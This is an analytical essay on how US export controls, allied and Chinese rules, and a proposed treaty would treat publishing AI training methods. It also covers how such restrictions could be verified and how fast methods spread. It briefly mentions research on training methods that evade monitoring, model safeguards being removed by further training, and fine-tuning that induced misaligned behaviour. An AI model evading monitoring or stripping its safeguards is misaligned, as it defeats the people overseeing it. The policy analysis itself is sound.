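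If an inventor wants a foreign patent, the US Patent Office's export rules apply to the application. BIS has delegated authority to the office to approve sending unpublished technology abroad in a patent application. That approval doesn't cover using the draft application to teach the method to a foreign team.

### Promises to get approval first

The government can also control publication through a contract. People who join the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) agree to submit their writing for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former officer's earnings from a book about the fall of Saigon because he had broken his agreement by skipping that review. The government didn't claim in the case that the book contained classified information.

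A standard clause in Defense Department contracts forbids contractors from releasing unclassified information about their work without written approval. The clause exempts information that is already in the public domain, so it restricts information only before publication. It also exempts projects that the department has agreed to treat as fundamental research.

An AI company can impose the same duty on its staff through an employment agreement. If the researcher posted her reward code in breach of such an agreement, the company could dismiss and sue her. The agreement would not bind a stranger who downloaded the code, though trade secret law might still apply to someone who knew the code had been taken improperly.

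The government could slow the publication of AI methods by contract, requiring review before publication in return for research grants or time on government computers. A laboratory that agreed to this would have a weak First Amendment complaint, and its results would lose the fundamental research exclusion while the restriction lasted. But a laboratory could decline the money, and in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013) the Supreme Court held that the government can't use a funding condition to control speech outside the program it pays for. A review requirement limited to the research under one grant would therefore probably survive a challenge, but one that covered everything the laboratory published would be more vulnerable.

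### Helping with a weapon

The ITAR restrict assistance separately from information. A US person needs the State Department's approval before helping a foreign person with a defense article, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Agreements, Off-Shore Procurement, and Other Defense Services* applies this requirement "whether or not technical data is to be disclosed." For example, an adviser needs approval even when relying entirely on information in the public domain.

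This can be reconciled with another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, which says that public domain information isn't subject to the ITAR's controls, if the ITAR controls assistance but not the information itself. A Norwegian arms manufacturer may download the researcher's paper and use it however it likes. But if the researcher joins a call to help the manufacturer adapt the method to its missile battery, she is providing a defense service, even if she only explains what the paper already says.

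Some cases between those two will be hard. If an engineer at the manufacturer emails her to ask what a symbol in one equation means, and mentions the missile battery, her one-line answer is literally assistance. The State Department would be unlikely to pursue her for it, but the definition sets no minimum amount of help.

To get approval, she would submit a proposed technical assistance agreement that names the defense article, describes the know-how she will provide, and states which countries are involved and how long the agreement will last. It can't take effect until the department approves it in writing. An exemption lets Americans help NATO countries maintain some US defense articles without such an agreement. But it excludes upgrades that improve performance, and the supporting data can't include source code. Adding an AI model to the battery's controls would almost certainly count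 as an upgrade.

The State Department (2024) proposed a new definition of defense services in July 2024, after looking for activities by Americans that gave foreign forces a critical advantage but weren't yet subject to the ITAR. The old definition was still in force in June 2026.

### Section 744.6 and the May 2025 statement

Section 744.6, the EAR's main restriction on giving help, applies to "US persons," which here includes anyone in the United States. A Chinese engineer in California is a US person under this section, even though the EAR treats her as a foreign person when a colleague shows her controlled source code.

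The Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids US persons to support any of these without a BIS license:

- nuclear explosive devices in most countries, and missiles in certain countries
- chemical or biological weapons anywhere, and some plants that make their ingredients
- military intelligence bodies, and certain military items meant for them, in China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the countries that the United States embargoes or designates as sponsors of terrorism

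"Support" includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows "may assist or benefit" one of these programs or bodies. The service doesn't have to involve an item subject to the EAR.

The section excludes published information and fundamental research only from its separate rules on chipmaking in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. Its exclusion for activities in the chip rules "does not, for example, limit the scope of paragraph (b)," which contains the weapons and military intelligence bans. The natural reading is that an American who teaches a public training method to a Chinese military intelligence unit needs a license. BIS would presume that it should deny the application.

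Restrictions on supporting military intelligence may apply regardless of what the model does. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a military intelligence end user as any intelligence or reconnaissance organization of a country's armed services or national guard, and even help with filling in web forms benefits such an organization. An army supply office seeking the same help wouldn't fit the definition, although the ITAR's rule on training foreign forces might apply if the work amounted to military training.

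In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to close much of that gap. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) would have extended section 744.6 to military end users, military production and intelligence end users outside the armed forces, using authority that Congress had added to ECRA. As of August 2026, section 744.6 did not include these changes.

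On May 13, 2025, the day it announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained how section 744.6 might apply to AI. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) is mostly about chips, but one of its three scenarios involves a US person whose work may help train an AI model for a party headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The statement defines training as feeding a model large amounts of data while using algorithms to evaluate and improve it. The researcher's method fits that definition reasonably well.

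Under this statement, helping a Chinese company train a model "may" need a license, but only if the person helping also knows that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

The statement isn't a regulation, but it could matter in an enforcement case. Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that BIS's guidance gives exporters the "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement. That seems too strong if it means everyone who has read the statement knows what a particular Chinese customer will do. It is more convincing as a warning against ignoring clues, since BIS doesn't allow people to "self-blind." For example, a researcher whose foreign contact uses a military email address can't protect herself by not asking why.

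### The call with the foreign team

Whether the researcher needs a license for her call about the failing run depends on who is on the other end. Her published paper is outside the EAR, but the setting from her notes and the fix she has never written down are EAR99 if they count as technology.

| Foreign team | Explaining the published paper | The unpublished setting and the new fix |
|---|---|---|
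| Norwegian company with a civilian product | No license | No license |
| Chinese company with no known tie to weapons or military intelligence | No license | Usually no license, after checking the Entity List and any warning signs |
| Chinese military intelligence unit | BIS license, which BIS would presumptively deny | The same |
| Norwegian manufacturer adapting the model for a missile battery | State Department approval | State Department approval |
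| University in Iran | Outside the EAR, but Treasury's rules need a check | Probably needs Treasury's permission |

If her foreign team is the Norwegian company, she can hold the call without asking the government. She should find out beforehand who will be on it and what they are building, because she has to stop helping if someone mentions a missile battery during the call.

The license requirement in the third row of the table could raise a First Amendment objection, since she would need a license to explain a paper she was free to publish. The government's best precedent is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice and training to designated terrorist groups, even on lawful activities. The Court stressed that the ban covered only speech to or in coordination with those groups and left people free to speak independently.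 Requiring a license for private lessons to a military intelligence unit looks similar, though a court might want more evidence of harm if the lessons were about web forms.

By contrast, the better interpretation of section 744.6 seems to be that a researcher who posts the paper for everyone performs no service for a Chinese military intelligence unit she has never dealt with. This holds even though the unit may well read the paper and she may well expect that. However, this interpretation is not stated directly in the section's paragraph on weapons and military intelligence.

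### Wassenaar, Europe and China

Other countries' rules matter because the foreign team may have know-how of its own to send back, and because a US restriction would be easier to get around if US allies didn't have a similar one.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of controlled items, which each member then writes into its own law. The members include the United States, Japan and most EU countries, but not China. The Arrangement's controls on technology don't apply to information in the public domain, to basic scientific research or to the minimum information needed for a patent application. "Public domain" here means almost the same as "published" in the EAR.

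Wassenaar's research exception is narrower than the American one. It covers work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. The researcher wants to make a model fill in web forms, so her project would probably not qualify even if she intended to publish everything. Under the EAR, her intention and freedom to publish would matter more than her practical goal. In a country that copied the Wassenaar wording, her unpublished notes would have less protection if her kind of method were on the control list.

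Wassenaar's members have already narrowed one control on software knowledge. In 2013 they added items related to "intrusion software," a category of hacking tools. Security researchers objected that these items could cover the details they exchange when they report a flaw, and in 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyberattacks. An entry for AI training methods would probably need similar exemptions, such as one for researchers who share a method to test its safety.

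The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, copies the Wassenaar exceptions. It also requires providers of technical assistance to get authorization if the authorities have warned that the items involved may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. Unlike section 744.6, this rule explicitly exempts assistance that only passes on public information or basic scientific research. A colleague in Berlin might therefore need no authorization under this rule to explain the researcher's published paper to the Chinese unit, although the researcher herself would need a license to do so. The colleague would still have to check sanctions and German law.

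China controls technology exports partly through a catalog of prohibited and restricted technologies. A company needs a license to transfer a restricted technology abroad, whether by sale, investment, patent license or technical service. In August 2020 the government added AI interface technology and systems that recommend content to individual users to the catalog. Many observers saw this as a way to give Beijing a say in the sale of TikTok. In 2025 Chinese officials again said they would review the export of technology in a TikTok deal.

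The case closest to the researcher's own field concerns Manus, an AI agent company that has Chinese founders and moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The next month, China's commerce ministry said it would assess whether the purchase complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment. Such a review can affect the transfer of staff, private code and know-how to a foreign owner, but it would have much less effect on a method the company had already published.

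China's technology export regulation doesn't appear to contain a general exclusion for published information like section 734.7, but the government sometimes writes one into a specific control. Its October 2025 rule on rare-earth technology, which it suspended the following month, exempted technology in the public domain, basic scientific research and information needed for ordinary patent applications. Chinese AI companies routinely publish model weights and papers on how they trained them, so the catalog hasn't ended open publication.

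### A treaty that would restrict research

None of these laws is meant to stop AI research in general. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, have drafted a treaty that would stop some of it. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt on progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe building it with anything like today's methods would risk human extinction.

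The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on training methods that could evade monitoring, and on better AI chips. An international body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which countries could not fund, host, teach or publish.

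The argument for including research is that a limit on computing power alone would keep getting weaker. The number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by an estimated factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 81 in four years. A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would then take about 1.2 × 10^22, close to the threshold below which the treaty requires no oversight.

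The researcher couldn't be sure how the treaty would treat her work. The draft permits research on specific applications that doesn't advance general abilities, and filling in web forms seems to be a specific application. But a reinforcement learning method that teaches a model to operate any computer program might count as a better way to train general-purpose systems. The international body would decide, and it could later change which research is permitted.

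The draft is aimed mainly at new methods. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used approved methods and nothing new. A professor's published paper might go on the approved list, but her next improvement could be illegal to publish. The ban on teaching and publishing has no exception for information that is already public, so it is less clear whether she could keep teaching an older public method if the body later prohibited that kind of research.

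The draft's commentary cites four sets of rules in support of the research ban, but none is a precedent for stopping a private American laboratory from publishing ordinary computer science. They are the "born secret" rule for nuclear data, the deemed export rules, the ITAR's old encryption controls, and invention secrecy orders. The courts never settled whether the nuclear rule is constitutional when applied to private work. The deemed export rules restrict sharing with foreigners but leave Americans free to publish. The government loosened the encryption controls while it was defending them in court, and secrecy orders apply only to people who seek a patent.

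A treaty wouldn't remove the constitutional problem. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that an international agreement can't free the government from the Bill of Rights. Congress would still have to write a publication ban that could overcome the presumption against prior restraints. The government could argue that the risk of extinction is grave enough to justify a prior restraint, but it would have to persuade a judge that a particular paper created that risk, and experts disagree about the risk itself.

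Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea," and that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more. This argument depends heavily on their forecast. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, or that a small group couldn't control it, would see the restrictions as a definite loss of freedom now in exchange for protection against an uncertain danger.

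The possible penalties make the vague boundary more worrying. The draft lets each country set its own penalties but says they should be strong enough to deter. Its commentary suggests that countries could explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity, which would be far more serious than a civil fine for an unlicensed export.

### Checking that researchers comply

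Seven months later, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examined how countries could check that others were obeying such limits. It takes no position on which research to ban. It lists 28 possible measures, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, inspectors inside AI companies, and software that flags forbidden work in a company's code.

One measure would require organizations and researchers whose permitted work came close to banned research to submit their results for review before publication. Reviewers, possibly helped by an automated classifier, would check that the results didn't include any banned research. Scher recognizes that computer scientists often work partly in public and would have to stop doing so in the high-risk fields. The researcher updates a public repository as she works, so she might need clearance for each change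 as well as for the finished paper.

Prepublication review would do little to stop someone willing to break the law. About half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100 chips provide, according to a 2025 estimate that Scher cites. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be more effective, because a secret project still needs people. Both would be less effective if AI systems did most of the research, since a company could copy an AI researcher instead of hiring another person.

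Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, even without perfect detection. He calls the figure speculative and gives no data for it. A large drop is plausible, because most researchers want legal jobs and most investors avoid illegal projects. But a government that secretly continued the work might have far more money and computing power than the academics who obeyed the ban.

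The study also warns that governments could use these tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Prepublication review seems especially open to this abuse. An official who wanted to delay an embarrassing paper, such as one about a flaw in a government AI system, could claim that it revealed a restricted training method, and outsiders couldn't check the claim without seeing the paper.

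## Would restricting published training methods slow their spread?

A US rule against publishing training methods would probably slow their spread only a little, because laboratories outside the United States publish many of the best methods and the rule wouldn't bind them. A developer can delay others by keeping a new method private, but recent cases suggest the delay lasts weeks or months. Chip controls are more likely to cause a longer delay, though they do little to slow the spread of methods that need few chips.

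### Where published recipes come from

Much of the public knowledge about training agents by reinforcement learning comes from China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. The paper described the training algorithm, the rules for scoring answers and two approaches that had failed. DeepSeek also released the model's weights, but not its training code or data.

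The algorithm has the model try each task several times and compares the attempts. An attempt that scores r gets the value (r − m) / s, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the attempts' scores. If one attempt in four succeeds, it gets about +1.7 and each failure gets about −0.6. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely.

Two months later, the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University published some of what DeepSeek had left out. Their first run with DeepSeek's algorithm scored 30 on a mathematics contest, while DeepSeek had reported 47 from the same starting model. Their paper, *DAPO*, describes four changes that raised the score to 50. One was to skip any task on which every attempt gets the same score, since r − m is then zero for every attempt and the model learns nothing from that task. They also released their code and training data.

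The closest match to the researcher's own work is *ComputerRL*, which Tsinghua and the Chinese company Zhipu published in August 2025. It explains how to train a model to operate a desktop computer by running thousands of virtual desktops at once. If the model settles too early on a few habits, the paper's fix is to pause the reinforcement learning and train the model on its own successful attempts.

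BIS can't stop Chinese authors from publishing. Even if it wrote an exception for AI code into section 734.7, a method developed and posted in Beijing would normally be outside the EAR because it isn't a US item. A treaty restricting research could bind Chinese authors only if China joined it.

The same pattern holds for weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists ten key open-weight releases from January 2025 to August 2026, nine of them Chinese. But weights alone don't reveal how a developer trained a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data required by the standard definition of open source AI.

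Chinese publication may not continue forever. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) argues that Chinese companies give models away to sell the products around them, which gives them a reason to continue. But *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips* (Hamamoto, 2026) cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on AI. If Beijing restricted publication too, an American restriction would have more effect.

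American researchers also still contribute a lot. DeepSeek's algorithm is a variant of one that OpenAI published in 2017, and nearly every large language model uses the transformer, a design that Google researchers published the same year. A US rule couldn't withdraw those papers, but it could keep the next equally important idea from foreign laboratories until they found it themselves.

### The foreign-availability test

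Congress recognized in ECRA's statement of policy that export controls the United States imposes alone are generally less effective for items that are widely available from foreign sources. The act also requires a process for assessing whether a foreign item is "comparable in quality" to a controlled American one and available in large enough quantities to make the US control ineffective.

Part 768 of the EAR sets out BIS's procedures for assessing foreign availability. An exporter can submit evidence that a comparable item exists, that buyers in the country concerned can get it, and that the supply is sufficient. If the Commerce Department agrees, it normally lifts the control, but the president can keep it in place on national security grounds.

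Exporters have argued successfully before that a control should be lifted because the product was available abroad. In 2015 BIS announced that China had its own adequate source of certain plasma etching machines, which cut patterns into silicon wafers, and removed the control on them. BIS has since controlled some etching tools that are more advanced, so a finding of foreign availability doesn't prevent it from controlling later versions of a product.

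The test is hard to apply to a training method. "Sufficient quantities" makes sense for machines, but anyone in the world can use a single public copy of a paper. Quality is harder to judge. If BIS listed private reward code for computer-use models, a laboratory could point to *ComputerRL* as a foreign equivalent, and BIS could answer that the laboratory's private code works better. To settle the question, they would have to train models with both and compare the results.

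The test is also a weak safeguard because exporters can use it only to challenge existing controls, and ECRA gives courts little power to review BIS's decisions. ECRA's process for emerging technologies includes an earlier review of foreign development, but the June 2026 order suggests that BIS may not wait for that process.

### How far open models trail closed ones

People often use the gap between open-weight and closed models to estimate how fast AI knowledge spreads. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score on an index of general ability. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, simply because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo,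 the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on December 3.

From January to May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months on its own index of general ability. Mozilla put the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks each kind of model can complete.

The gap seems to be wider for hacking. In October 2026, Barry of Epoch AI put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put an earlier version of GLM-5.3 four to seven months behind. That earlier version matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, but only one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks.

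The measured gap between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the shorter figures may understate the gap.

Measuring the gap in months can also obscure a large difference on the hardest problems. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages. Kimi K3 never exploited a flaw to run arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so with about 20.

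### Why a lag in models isn't a lag in methods

None of these estimates measures how long a training method stays secret. If two laboratories know the same method but one has a tenth of the chips, the one with fewer chips will probably release its model later or produce a worse one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. That difference could explain much of the gap.

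Data could also explain some of it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed laboratories will benefit from reinforcement learning on feedback from their own users. A rival could know the method without having the users to provide that feedback.

A laboratory can also catch up through distillation, which means training on a closed model's answers without learning how its developer produced them. According to Tech Policy Press, some administration officials suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones. If the allegation is right, the gap between Chinese and American models is narrow partly because of distillation, not just shared methods.

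Release dates are also misleading, because a developer may use a model internally for months before selling it. A three-month gap between public models could therefore occur whether rivals already know the method or still haven't worked it out after a year.

### How long a withheld method stays ahead

The best argument for restricting methods is that good ones save a lot of computing power. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 results from models built between 2012 and 2023, and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months.

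On that estimate, a laboratory whose methods are t months out of date needs 2^(t/8) times as much computing power to get the same result. With a four-month delay it needs about 1.4 times as much, and with a one-year delay about 2.8 times. Someone who could keep every new method from a rival for a year would gain a real advantage.

But one method rarely accounts for a year's progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the innovations from the same period and found that most had small effects. The transformer accounted for most of the gains it could explain. Keeping a hundred ordinary papers offline might therefore achieve very little. Restricting the next transformer might achieve a lot, but officials would have to recognize its importance before anyone had used it at scale. Both studies also measure how well models learn to predict text,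 so their figures may not apply to the researcher's kind of reinforcement learning.

Three cases give a rough idea of how long others take to catch up when a developer withholds something.

| What the developer withheld | Who caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's weights, though OpenAI published a paper on its method in May 2020 | Meta, which shared the weights of a similar model in May 2022 | 23 months |
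| Weights and training method of o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in September 2024 | DeepSeek, with R1 in January 2025 | 130 days |
| R1's training code and data, in January 2025 | ByteDance and Tsinghua, with *DAPO* in March 2025 | About eight weeks |

Raschka also says that R1 was 130 days behind the closed models, which is the time between the two releases. DeepSeek had already shown a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI's.

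OpenAI did reveal the main idea behind o1-preview, which was to use large-scale reinforcement learning to teach a model to think for longer. That idea may have been the most valuable part. DeepSeek had also been working on similar methods since at least February 2024, so the 130 days may not measure how long it took to rediscover OpenAI's method. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the view that keeping training details secret protects a lead for years.

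In the oldest case, other developers could read about the method the whole time. Meta had to find a reason to spend the money, gather the data and run the chips for months. By 2025 far more laboratories had large clusters and experienced staff, and they closed the later gaps faster even though they had less information. Three cases can't prove much, but they fit the view that chips, skilled staff and motivation mattered more than access to the paper.

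The *DAPO* case is the most relevant to the researcher's private notes. Another team reached 30 points using DeepSeek's public description, and the missing details accounted for roughly 17 more. That gap is large, but a capable team closed it in about eight weeks and then published its method.

### Secrecy before AI

Government secrecy has sometimes worked better than these cases suggest. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office put secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications in fields such as radar and synthetic materials, and lifted nearly all of the orders when the war ended. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross found that the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view.

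The orders also led some companies to move their patenting into other fields, an effect that lasted until at least 1960. They made it harder to turn inventions into products, and later inventors built on those inventions less.

The wartime program had advantages that an AI rule would lack. It covered unpublished inventions by people who mostly wanted to help win the war, and the fighting had already cut many contacts with the enemy. Keeping an invention secret also doesn't stop a rival from inventing it independently, and the study's main findings don't measure whether rivals did so.

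Researchers can independently rediscover a method that has been kept secret, as happened in cryptography. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, and GCHQ kept it secret. Three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it, and it became a foundation of internet security. The rediscovery took four years and required no leak, even though the field had very few researchers. AI has many thousands, and a good share of them are working on the same problems.

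### Chokepoints

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a stage that users can't easily avoid and that only a few suppliers control. A published training method is nearly the opposite, because anyone who has it can share it with everyone else for free.

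The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, lists four chokepoints: chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and "model know-how" (FDD (2025)). Including know-how is reasonable if it means private notes and the experience of a laboratory's staff, which few people have and which nobody gets by downloading a model. But a laboratory can protect these with good security and employment contracts, and an export license requirement wouldn't stop a thief. Published know-how is not a chokepoint, because anyone can read it.

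Export controls are much better suited to chips than to published training methods. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, buyers can't copy them, and large data centers are hard to hide. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis, estimates that strict enforcement would raise the US lead over China in available computing power from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. Such enforcement would involve stopping chip smuggling, controlling remote rental and withdrawing licenses for one of Nvidia's chips.

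By the eight-month estimate, doubling the lead in computing power has about the same effect as putting Chinese laboratories eight months further behind on every training method. A publication rule seems unlikely to cause that delay, because those laboratories write many of the papers themselves. The comparison is rough because Rhodium counts all the computing power available in each country, and no laboratory uses all of it for training.

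The chip lead may not last. Rhodium estimates a lead of 5 to 17 times in 2030 under strict enforcement, depending mostly on how many chips China can make. Smuggling also matters, though an expert quoted in The Cipher Brief says that the controls are effective even at today's level of smuggling, and that technology to verify a chip's location could make smuggling negligible.

Critics reply that computing power matters less as methods improve. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek are adapting to hardware limits by making their algorithms more efficient. ICLE, a law and economics research center, thinks the debate overstates the long-term importance of chips and neglects the cloud services and security systems through which people use AI. Just Security accepts that controls may gain time but doubts they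 can determine who leads.

An efficient public method helps laboratories with few chips, but laboratories with many chips can also use it to train better models. Such methods reduce the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability, so chip controls are better at preserving a lead than at keeping a particular ability out of reach forever.

Chip controls are least effective at stopping small projects like the foreign team's, which needs few chips. They do affect the people training the largest models, who are also the ones most governments worry about.

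### What a restriction would cost

If BIS brought training methods under a broad license requirement, American laboratories would first have to work out which of their own staff were allowed to read them. MacroPolo, a former think tank, estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers at US institutions had undergraduate degrees from China, slightly more than had them from the United States. Laboratories might have to apply for a license to share each new method with those who are still foreign persons, unless BIS made an exception like the one it made for chip engineers.

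Researchers who can't read their colleagues' work have a good reason to take jobs in other countries. Tech Policy Press warns that sweeping, ambiguous controls could break up the international teams that produced many of today's best models and lead allies to build alternatives. The number of researchers who would leave is hard to estimate, but they would take with them unpublished skills that the rule was meant to protect.

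Safety research would suffer too, because outsiders need to know how developers train models before they can find out what goes wrong. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., February 2025) showed that training a model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The team found the effect in an OpenAI model and in an open-weight Chinese one, and published its training data. Within four months, OpenAI researchers reported a likely cause. Under a license requirement, the Betley team, which worked across several countries, might have needed permission just to share its training files.

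Publication can also help attackers. A paper on how to remove a model's safeguards by further training is useful both to people who want to test the safeguards and to people who want to remove them. That is a decent argument for withholding a few specific details, as security researchers do with software flaws, but a poor one for restricting a whole field. Just Security similarly argues that export controls on open models would likely harm American innovation without effectively reducing foreign risks.

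Foreign developers would also gain a selling point. After the June 2026 order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, the Japanese company Sakana AI advertised its system as available "without the risk of export controls," according to Lawfare. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries without a leading AI developer to keep open-weight models as a hedge, partly because the US government had shown that it could cut off access within days. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

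An advertisement doesn't show that customers left, and most of those who did probably returned when the models did. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) sees the quick reversal as a sign that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. That may have contributed, but Anthropic had also added a safeguard by then, which gave the government another reason to lift the order. A permanent rule on training methods would give foreign customers and researchers a stronger reason to look elsewhere, because they couldn't expect it to end in three weeks as the order did.
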